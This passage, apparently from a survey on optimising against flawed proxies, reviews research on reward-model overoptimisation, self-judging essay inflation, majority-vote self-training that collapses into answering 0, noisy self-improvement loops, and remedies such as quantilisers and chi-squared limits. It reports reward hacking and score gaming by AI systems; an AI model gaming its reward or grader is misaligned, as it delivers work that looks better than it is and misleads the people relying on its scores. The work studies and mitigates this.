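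Making a planner avoid uncertainty can be harmful. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) penalised a planner for choosing actions whose results its world model was unsure about, and collisions rose from 26% to 34%. The model's uncertainty was largely unrelated to how close the planner came to an obstacle. Using signals tied directly to collisions, such as the smallest distance measured by a laser sensor, reduced the collision rate to 1–14% without changing the world model.

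A planner can also follow the learned policy unless it has a good reason to intervene. *Second Thoughts* (2026) simulates the policy's own actions several times to measure how much the predicted return varies by chance, then checks whether the returns of alternative plans differ by more than that. This filters out plans that win through random variation in the model's predictions, but an error that the model repeats every time would still pass.

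### Designs and translations

The same problem arises outside games and robotics. Engineers who want a better protein or machine part may have only a fixed collection of past designs with measured results, because testing new ones is expensive. They can train a network to predict the results, then adjust a design by gradient ascent to maximise its predicted result. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) explains that this search drifts towards designs unlike any in the collection, which the predictor overrates and which perform badly in reality. It proposes running such a search during training and teaching the predictor to give lower scores to the designs the search finds. The optimiser here is a separate program, so this case is closer to an outside attack on a network than to an agent exploiting errors in its own model.

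A machine translation system searches for the translation that its own network gives the highest probability. The network assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a translation's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. The usual search method, beam search, extends only a few promising partial translations one word at a time, so it can miss the most probable translation.

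Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a method that always finds a model's most probable translation, and used it to translate a standard set of English sentences into German. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search usually missed the most probable translation, even when it kept 100 candidates at once.

The network's scores favour short outputs because every extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one. As an invented example, if each word of a good 20-word translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.0008. An empty translation scores higher than that if the network gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately. The network can therefore correctly give an empty translation a very low probability and still score it above every individual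 sentence.

The exact search showed that the network's probability is a flawed measure of translation quality. In practice, a weaker search hides this flaw. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, reports that one system's translations were best when beam search kept ten candidates and became too short when it kept more.

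## How much do language models lose when selected or trained on learned scores?

A translation system ranks sentences by their probability under its own network, but developers of chat models more often rank answers with a separate reward model. Before 2022, nobody had carefully measured how far they could optimise answers for such a score before the answers got worse. Measuring this with human ratings costs too much, because every newly optimised batch of answers needs new ratings. Gao and colleagues instead used a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. Then they optimised a GPT-3 model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

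They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The average gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

with α and β fitted separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score rises at first and β is how quickly that gain wears off. They chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted a run with 60,000.

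Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, this is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL. With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.8 standard deviations of the gold score at 4 nats, or about 147 candidates. It falls to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million candidates. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

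Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked at a higher KL and reached a higher value. The size of the model that wrote the answers mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning at first produced lower gold scores than best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak.

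These are averages over many prompts, and results for individual prompts are far less regular. For example, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Its highest-scoring answer out of ten was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 30 it was an answer about something used for stirring liquid (−0.15), out of 100 a description of a tornado (−0.34), and out of 30,000 a pothole (0.55). The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so it makes mistakes too, and this design can't measure them.

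Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the language model on pairs of better and worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the quality of the trained model's answers, as judged by GPT-4, also rises and then falls as KL increases. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

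### How much does more preference data help?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Suppose that true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, that the proxy learns from M comparisons, and that K is the KL budget. They prove that no method can gain more than

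σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula contains two limits on the gain. The first is σ√(2K), because the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and σ√(2K) is the smallest value of this bound. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Even someone who knew which of these was best would gain no more than about σ√(2 log(2pM)), the expected maximum of 2pM normal draws.

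If 1% of answers are relevant, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.3σ and 300,000 allow at most 4.2σ, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the limit. The useful KL budget rises from about 2.6 to 8.7 nats, and optimisation beyond that brings no further gain.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The exact form is less certain, because log M explained 99.0% and fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the gold model's choices were noisy. With the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly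 better than log M.

The theory implies that collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly, and that developers should increase optimisation pressure no faster than the logarithm of the amount of data. It doesn't explain why gold scores fall after the peak. Its proof that the ceiling is nearly reachable uses the average true reward given the data as the proxy, like the posterior mean in Smith and Winkler's remedy. With such a proxy, extra pressure never lowers the expected reward. For the score to fall, the proxy must be wrong in ways the data don't justify. The measured peaks are a best case, because the researchers used the gold model to find the right n.

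### Two proxies with the same largest error

Wahi gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A system can produce five outputs, and two proxies score them:

| Output | Chance in one draw | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

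A single random draw has an average true reward of 0.3085. Best-of-n returns an output if all n draws score no higher than it does and at least one of them is that output. Under proxy A, for example, a draw is c or lower with probability 0.96 and b or lower with probability 0.8, so best-of-n returns c with probability 0.96ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ. At n = 8 that is 55%. Weighting the true rewards by these probabilities gives:

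| n | Average true reward, proxy A | Average true reward, proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Each proxy overrates one output by 0.9, but these outputs differ in how common they are. Proxy A overrates d and e, which together make up 4% of draws. A small search rarely finds them and benefits from A's correct ranking of a, b and c. From n = 87 onwards, the search finds them often enough to do worse than a single random draw. Proxy B overrates a, which the system produces half of the time, so the search already does worse than a single draw at n = 2.

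An ordinary accuracy test would catch proxy B but not proxy A. On random pairs of different outputs, proxy A picks the better one 94% of the time and proxy B only 21%. Proxy A resembles the diamond agent's concept, which works on common stones but fails on a plan that the agent seldom imagines.

The method of optimisation also matters. Wahi tested a restricted method in which a single adjustable number shifts the probabilities, to represent the limited changes that a prompt can make. Under proxy A, this method could not concentrate probability on e and ended with a true reward of 0.60. Under proxy B, it ended at 0.04 because it could easily shift probability to the overrated output.

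### How often does best-of-n hurt in practice?

Real reward models turn out to resemble proxy B in a few cases and neither proxy in most, at least at the values of n that developers can afford. Gui and colleagues used public data with 32 answers per prompt from four language models. The five tasks were mathematics, graduate-level science, broad academic knowledge, following instructions and writing code. In the six combinations of task and reward model where top-scoring answers were worse than average, all involving code, the damage was sometimes large. Four of them clearly lost correct answers by n = 32:

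| Reward model | Best n | Loss of correct answers between the best n and n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 percentage points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 percentage points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 percentage points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 percentage points |

For the last three, picking an answer at random would have been better than any selection. Size alone didn't prevent this, since Nemotron has 340 billion parameters. Selecting from 32 candidates is light optimisation pressure, about 2.5 nats.

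Gui and colleagues then tested which measurements could have predicted the harm. They took measurements on half of the prompts and checked on the other half whether a lower n would have given better answers. They compared predictors by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing). The share of correct answers among the top eighth of scores had an AUC of 0.98. The ordinary accuracy of the reward model's rankings had an AUC of 0.97, and the data don't show which of the two is better. The spread of the upper scores, which can be measured without checking any answers, had an AUC of only 0.36, worse than guessing. One would expect the spread alone to be a poor predictor if the damage depends on which answers carry the large errors.

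They also tested larger searches in mathematics, with 256 answers per problem (about 4.5 nats) and four reward models. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none of the curves fell by a statistically significant amount. One model, Tulu, lost 6 percentage points between n = 4 and n = 256 when given only the answers. This loss disappeared when the researchers kept the usual conversation format and masked the question, so the unusual format may have caused it.

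These tests cover only the answers that a language model ordinarily produces. Developers can change what the model produces by repeatedly revising its prompt to raise a grader's scores. Wahi reports a case from a commercial system in which a language model judged whether another model had given the right reasons for finding a defect. One revision of the prompt raised the pass rate from 23% to 80% by adopting vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the share of reported defects that were real stayed the same.

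### When the writer is also the judge

In all of these cases, the score came from a different network. A language model that grades its own work is closer to the diamond agent, because the writer and the grader share learned concepts. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one model acted as both judge and author for 23 personal essays for college applications. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Three people with a humanities background scored every version using the same criteria, without knowing its history.

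With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's held steady. The judge and the human raters agreed throughout only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human raters saw no improvement after the first round or thought the essay got worse. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but by less, and the human scores for later versions of its essays were rising. Both models are now several generations old.

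Pan and colleagues suspect that author and judge drift towards an essay that both misjudge, because they share the same weaknesses. But when they gave each essay to a fresh copy of the same model that had not seen the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the essays exploited an error in the model's concept of good writing, the fresh copy should have overrated them too. The inflation also lost statistical significance when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, even when this meant that one of them saw more of the history. The judge's error seems to have come more from the shared conversation than from the essay. An agent that plans at length in one context could have the same problem, since its judgement of a plan would depend on the reasoning that produced it.

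Pan and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues (2023), who found that language models ranking answers favour model-written answers over human-written ones more than human judges do. This bias is in judging finished work, so it can distort a choice between a model's answer and a person's even without a long search.

### Training on one's own agreement

A model can also learn from its own judgement, which applies far more optimisation pressure than a few rounds of editing. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems without giving it the answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and those that reached the most common final answer received a reward of 1, while the rest received 0. Agreement is a reasonable proxy for correctness at first, because a model's most common answer is right more often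 than a typical single attempt.

At its best, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on new competition problems. On two of the three training sets, it matched the peak accuracy from training with correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with correct answers kept improving the model. As accuracy fell, the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

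The reward allows this because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a milder-looking version with Qwen2.5-3B. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel after deriving the right formula. Both answers earned full reward. The model still had the knowledge to solve these problems, but training had taught it to give a different final answer.

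Even without such a trick, training on agreement can reinforce a mistake. Suppose a model answers 12 to a problem in 40% of attempts and 15, the correct answer, in 30%. The vote will usually favour 12, and training on that result makes 12 more common, so the next vote favours it more strongly. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, this process converges on whichever answer was most common at the start.

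It is then surprising that the method helps at all. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by how training combines problems. Each training step sums the changes suggested by a batch of problems and applies the total to one set of weights. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If B problems all push the weights partly in one useful direction, that part of the sum grows in proportion to B. Errors in unrelated directions grow only with √B, so they matter less in a large batch, but errors that share a direction grow as fast as the useful part.

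Random errors in the labels illustrate this. If someone flips each correct reward r, which is 0 or 1, with probability ε, its average becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε) × r

The training method compares each answer with the average for its problem, so the constant ε cancels. When 30% of rewards are flipped at random, the expected step shrinks to 40% of its size but keeps its direction. Wilson and colleagues confirmed this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They then flipped about 20% of the rewards by applying the same rule to every problem, penalising the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones. The cosine between the resulting step and the correct one, which is 1 when they point the same way, fell to 0.29. With 31% of rewards flipped by this rule, it was −0.13, so the step pointed slightly away from the correct one.

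Majority-vote rewards were wrong for 7.5% of answers, but the cosine was 1.00. The cosine for a separate reward model was slightly lower, at 0.98, because the model scores certain kinds of answer too highly on every problem. The diamond agent's preference for sparkle is also an error shared across cases, and answering 0 to every problem is an extreme example.

Training Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with majority-vote rewards, which reward answers that match the model's own most common answer, raised the accuracy of single answers on 500 mathematics problems by 23.7 percentage points. Rewards based on the correct answers raised it by 26.2. The accuracy of the model's majority answer rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority-vote rewards, but reached 84.5% with correct rewards. On the training problems, the model's self-assigned reward exceeded its real accuracy by 9 percentage points at the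 start and 15 at the end. With correct rewards, this gap stayed at 9 to 10 points.

Twenty steps are too few to show the kind of collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw after hundreds. But over nine steps, the errors of successive steps added up slightly faster than independent errors would, so the cancellation within a batch may not last over a long run.

The changing standard seems to contribute to the collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on fixed majority answers from the original model, training stayed stable and did about as well as with the changing vote. But Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model gave far less of the useful step than labels from the current model, despite being nearly as accurate. The two results may not conflict, because Wilson and colleagues tested a different model for far fewer steps.

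### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Many systems now improve themselves by rewriting their instructions, tools or code and keeping any version that scores higher on a set of test questions. These questions have correct answers, so the scorer has no learned concept to exploit. The scores are still noisy when the set is small, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) treats each decision about whether to keep a version as a case of the optimizer's curse.

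In their model, the system proposes K changes at a time. The true effects of these changes have a standard deviation of s, and each measured effect has its own error with a standard deviation of e. The measured gain of the best-looking change then exceeds its true gain by an average of

κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, about 1.03 for K = 4. This is the error's share of the total variance, e²/(s² + e²), multiplied by how far the winner stands above the average change. Errors that all the proposals share add nothing on average if the questions are fresh.

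For example, suppose that the true effects of changes vary by 3 percentage points and that measuring them on 16 questions adds an error of 5.6 points. The highest-scoring of four changes then looks about 5 points better than it is. With 256 questions, the error falls to 1.4 points and the overstatement to 0.6.

The overstatement grows when the loop accepts only changes that appear to help, because most changes may be harmful. Consider a single change that really lowers accuracy by e, the same size as the typical error. Its measured effect is right on average. The loop accepts it only if the error exceeds +e, which happens 16% of the time, and errors that pass this test average

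e × φ(1) / (1 − Φ(1)) ≈ 1.53 × e

The loop therefore records a gain of about 0.53e each time it accepts a change that costs it e.

Hu and Tang had Qwen models write four new versions of their own instructions in each round and checked the results on 600 separate questions. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of the proposals were improvements. In a study whose design they fixed in advance, the final score on 16 selection questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the separate questions. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The larger set also led to better instructions for classifying questions by type, raising the smaller model's real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but it made no clear difference in school mathematics.

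Reported gains could be large even when a system began with good instructions and had little left to gain. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B rewriting its own instructions and for GEPA, a published prompt optimiser. The tasks were classifying general questions and classifying bank customers' requests.

| System and task | Reported gain, 16 questions | Real gain | Reported gain, 256 questions | Real gain |
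|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, general questions | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, bank requests | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, general questions | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, bank requests | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The rows for Qwen3.5-4B come from only four runs each. After four more runs, the average overstatement with 16 questions was 16.3 points for general questions and 11.5 for bank requests.

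A stricter rule for accepting changes seems the obvious remedy. If the average proposal has a true effect of μ, which is usually negative, the shrinkage argument says that a loop with independent errors should accept a change only if its measured gain exceeds

−μ × e² / s²

With an average effect of −5 points, an error of 6 and a spread of 3, the threshold is 20 points. A loop that accepts any positive gain uses the right threshold only if its proposals have an average effect of zero.

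None of the stricter rules improved whole runs. With 16 questions, a version of the Bayesian rule calibrated on pilot runs ended 2.1 points below accepting any apparent gain. A rule that chose a change on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below. Both differences could be due to chance. Requiring statistical significance lowered scores more, by 7 to 12 points in classifying general questions, because it also rejected real improvements.

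Hu and Tang suggest that the simple rule becomes stricter when a loop reuses its questions. A version that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and later proposals have to beat it. This protects the loop from some harmful changes but may also block some good ones. Hu and Tang did not isolate the effect, and drawing new questions each round did not improve the final result in the one setting they tried.

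Reporting was easier to improve. Testing the first and last versions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average overstatement, using about a tenth of the resources the loop spent on its own testing. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, as large as many of the gains.

### Which losses were large?

The self-improvement loops were graded externally, since the model only proposed the changes and the score depended on correct answers. The essay editing and the majority-vote training depended on the model's own judgement.

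| Source of the score | Pressure | What happened to real quality |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models, five tasks | Best of 32, about 2.5 nats | Clear losses of 6 to 17 points with four reward models, all in writing code |
| Separate reward models, mathematics | Best of 256, about 4.5 nats | No significant loss when the reward model saw the question in its usual format |
| Correct answers to 16 questions | Up to 20 rounds of rewriting | Usually level or better, but 13 to 20 points below the reported score |
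| GPT-3.5's own grades | Five rounds of editing | Human scores fell in the last round |
| Own majority answer | 20 training steps | Large gains, though majority answers ended 7 points behind training on correct answers |
| Own majority answer, hard problems | More than 400 to 600 training steps | Accuracy collapsed |

The rows don't use a common scale for optimisation pressure, so they can't show whether a model's own judgement is easier to exploit than a separate grader. The worst loss came from the longest optimisation run, in which the standard changed along with the model. Comparing plans doesn't change a planner's concept of diamond, but an agent that also trained on its own verdicts would be in the same position as the model that learned to answer 0.

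## What reduces the exploitation, and what does it cost?

Someone who compared the model's answers with the correct ones could have stopped training before it learned to answer 0 to everything. Most remedies are for cases where nobody can make that comparison. Bayesian shrinkage is one, but it requires knowing how noisy every score is. Other remedies keep the agent close to behaviour that people already trust, or lower the scores of options that the evaluator may have misjudged. All these remedies give up some useful optimisation and depend on knowledge that their users must have.

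### Picking at random from the best fraction

A quantiliser takes a trusted distribution of plans, ranks the plans by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed this design, and the institute summarised it in *New paper* (2015). For the diamond agent, the trusted distribution might be the plans that experienced workshop staff would suggest, weighted by how often they would suggest each one. With q = 0.1, the agent picks at random from the 10% of these plans that its diamond concept rates highest.

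Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it. Plans below the cut-off have Q(a) = 0. Plans above it become 1/q times as likely as before, because together they made up a share q and now make up everything. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so for any harm h(a) ≥ 0 that the score overlooks,

Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) h(a)

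Suppose the staff's plans cause a disaster one time in a million. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 then causes one at most one time in 100,000, and a quantiliser with q = 0.001 at most one time in 1,000. This holds even if the diamond concept ranks every disastrous plan at the top, in which case an argmax planner would certainly pick one.

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it never makes a plan more than n times as likely as it is in the distribution being sampled. But a quantiliser achieves a higher average score for the same risk. If scores are normally distributed, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of ten samples averages 1.54. MIRI reports Taylor's proof that quantilising is the best strategy among those with the same limit on harm.

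Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee in terms of true value. If the score never understates a plan's true value, and overstates it by an average of k across the trusted distribution, then the chosen plan's average true value is at least its average score minus k/q. The table gives this bound for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and k = 0.01.

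| Fraction kept (q) | Average score | Largest possible average error (k/q) | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.026 | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is strongest when the agent keeps about the top 2.6%. If k were ten times as large, the best fraction to keep would be about 18% and the guarantee would fall to 0.90. Designers therefore need to estimate k, which they can do from ordinary plans without knowing where the large errors are.

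Softer selection also makes more concepts good enough to use. If the designers want to guarantee a true value of at least 1, they can accept a concept with an average error of up to 0.075 when q = 0.1. When q = 0.001, the limit is 0.0024, about thirty times stricter. One proposal is to set q from a measured limit on the concept's error, so that the agent searches harder only when its concept has proved more reliable. Its proposer concedes that this would restrict what the agent can do and that people would be tempted to bypass it.

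### Which distribution deserves the trust?

Turner and Baker asked what the trusted distribution should be, and whether any value of q would leave mostly plans that produce real diamonds. If the distribution treats every sequence of actions as equally likely, there may be no such value. For example, if one random sequence in 10¹² produces a lot of diamond and one in 10¹⁰ fools the diamond concept, about 99% of the high-scoring plans are fakes, whatever the value of q.

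Plans that people would suggest are a better starting point. Suppose one in ten of the staff's plans produces a lot of diamond, and one in 10,000 is a fake that doesn't but gets a higher score from the learned concept than any real one. If the agent picks at random from the top 10% of these plans (q = 0.1), it picks a fake 0.1% of the time. With q = 0.001 it does so 10% of the time, and with q = 0.0001 it always does. The drawback is that the agent will hardly ever use a method the staff wouldn't have thought of.

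MIRI also notes that quantilisers behave poorly when they make many decisions in a row. If an agent quantilises ten successive choices with q = 0.1, a disaster that requires a particular choice at every step can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. Quantilising once over complete ten-step plans limits the increase to a factor of 10, but the agent then selects much less strongly overall.

The guarantee for true value also requires that the score never underestimate a plan's true value by more than a known amount. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be arbitrarily large, only copying the trusted distribution has any guarantee. The benefits and harms can cancel out in the distribution's average, and the quantiliser may then keep only the harmful plans. If the harms have a known limit and the benefits don't, either copying or full optimisation has a better guarantee than quantilising.

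The random choice in quantilising stops the agent from relying on a single plan. Adding a bonus for typical behaviour to the score doesn't have the same effect. *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent maximising the combined score still tends to settle on one fixed action. If the harm happens to be concentrated in that action, all of it occurs every time.

Carey tested quantilisers on three tasks with misleading scores. A car had to cross a hill but scored points for being far to the right, and a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward. In a pinball game, players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a tactic the true reward penalised. The quantilisers learned from the top-scoring fraction of people's recorded attempts. In all three tasks, they earned more true reward than agents trained to maximise the score.

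However, copying all the attempts did slightly better than quantilising with the car and in pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. Quantilising clearly beat copying only for the hopping robot with q = 0.01, which left about 38 of 3,835 attempts to learn from. The experiments are therefore better evidence for avoiding full optimisation than for quantilising in particular. The networks also only approximated the top fraction they were meant to imitate. In a discussion published by Forethought, one participant said that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem. When q isn't too small, a system can instead generate many plans and pick one at random from the best.

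### Limiting the chi-squared divergence

Quantilising limits how much more likely any single plan can become, whereas a chi-squared limit restricts an average over all plans. Let w(a) be the probability of plan a under the new policy π divided by its probability under the reference policy D. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (w(a) − 1)² over plans drawn from D, and it is zero when π and D are identical.

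This divergence limits how much the average error can rise. Since w − 1 averages zero under D, the change in the average error X is

E_π[X] − E_D[X] = E_D[(w − 1) × (X − E_D[X])]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. So

E_π[X] − E_D[X] ≤ √(χ² × var(X))

where var(X) is the variance of the error under the reference policy. A quantiliser has χ² = 1/q − 1, so with q = 0.1 its average error can be at most 3 standard deviations above the reference policy's, and with q = 0.001 at most 32. The limit that Bakshi and Bose derived for planners is a special case, in which taking the single best of N equally likely plans gives χ² = N − 1.

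KL has no such limit when errors are heavy-tailed, because it grows only with the logarithm of w, whereas chi-squared grows with w. In the earlier example, some outputs went from a probability of 10⁻¹² to 0.001. The KL divergence was only 0.02 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 0.001²/10⁻¹², or one million. The chi-squared limit holds only if the error has a finite variance under the reference policy, and the heaviest-tailed errors don't have one.

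Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used this divergence to train agents on flawed rewards. Suppose the score and the true value have a correlation of r under the reference policy, and rescale both to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The score is then r times the true value plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². Applying the inequality to the remainder gives

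gain in true value ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

For example, if r = 0.9 and χ² = 4, the score must rise by more than 0.87 standard deviations before any real improvement is guaranteed. If no policy achieves this, the safe choice is to keep the reference policy.

For agents that act over time, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. Comparing only the actions taken in each situation can miss small differences that add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent rewarded for saving money gave slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy, and the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

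The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Developers normally use the KL method, which compares only the choices in each situation.

| Task | Reference policy | No limit | KL limit | Chi-squared limit | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
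| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language-model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

In traffic and glucose control, training with the chi-squared limit achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11%, and a KL limit on the situations reached did better, scoring −10.24. For language models, the small advantage of chi-squared over KL is within the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each limit using the true reward, which developers usually can't see.

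The pandemic result illustrates the main drawback. Suppose a reference policy would try a brilliant plan once in a million attempts, and a new policy uses it half the time. The new policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference is about 250,000, which would allow the average error to rise by up to 500 standard deviations. The divergence would be the same for an equally rare plan that scores well only because of the evaluator's error, so a strict limit rules out both. If the reference policy never tries a plan, any policy that does has infinite divergence. The agent can therefore use the reference policy's best plans more often, but it can't make a new discovery its usual behaviour.

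### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A pessimistic agent lowers an option's score when it has reason to doubt that score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adapts an existing exploration method to do this for best-of-n. Reinforcement-learning researchers sometimes train one network to predict another's output and reward an agent for reaching situations where the prediction is poor, since those are probably new to the agent. Yu and colleagues instead subtract the prediction error from the option's score.

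They first have a language model write ordinary answers to training questions. A small predictor network learns to reproduce the internal activations that these answers cause in the reward model. It doesn't need to know which answers are correct. For a new answer y, the adjusted score is

score(y) − λ × (prediction error on y)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The system then picks the answer with the highest adjusted score. If an answer is unlike the ones the predictor learned from, the prediction is usually poor and the penalty large.

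Yu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and an OpenAssistant reward model, using up to 512 answers per question. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other two sets contain harder mathematics and varied reasoning puzzles. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
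|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined method gained 3.3 percentage points at the best n and 9.6 points at n = 512. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative and compares the new method's best accuracy with the old method's accuracy at n = 512.

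On the two harder sets, the system did better when it picked the most familiar answer without using the reward model. Part of the penalty's benefit comes from filtering out badly formatted answers. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required format for the final answer, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easy problems, where most answers are right, the penalty helps by removing those in the wrong format. This improves results on these tests, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty would catch a well-presented mistake.

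More elaborate predictors reproduced the reward model's activations more accurately but gave lower final accuracy, at 78–80% compared with 81–82% for simpler ones. If a predictor is also accurate on strange answers, its error doesn't distinguish them from ordinary ones. Predicting the activations of a random network, as the exploration method does, gave at most 74.9% accuracy at n = 512.

The paper's theorem compares the penalty with plain best-of-n in a simplified setting. Answers are normally distributed points in a space with familiar and unfamiliar directions. The reward model scores the familiar directions correctly, but its score also depends on the unfamiliar ones, which have no effect on true value. If the two parts of the score vary equally, best-of-n achieves 1/√2, or 71%, of the best possible gain. With 1,000 answers, that is 2.29 standard deviations out of a possible 3.24. With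 a suitable penalty, the shortfall stays below a fixed amount however large n is, so as n grows, it shrinks towards zero as a share of the possible gain.

In this setting, plain best-of-n keeps improving as n grows, so the theorem doesn't explain the falling accuracy in the experiments. The theorem also assumes that nothing unfamiliar is valuable. A diamond agent with this penalty would reject the hall of cut glass if it had never seen one, but would also reject an unfamiliar and better way of making diamonds.

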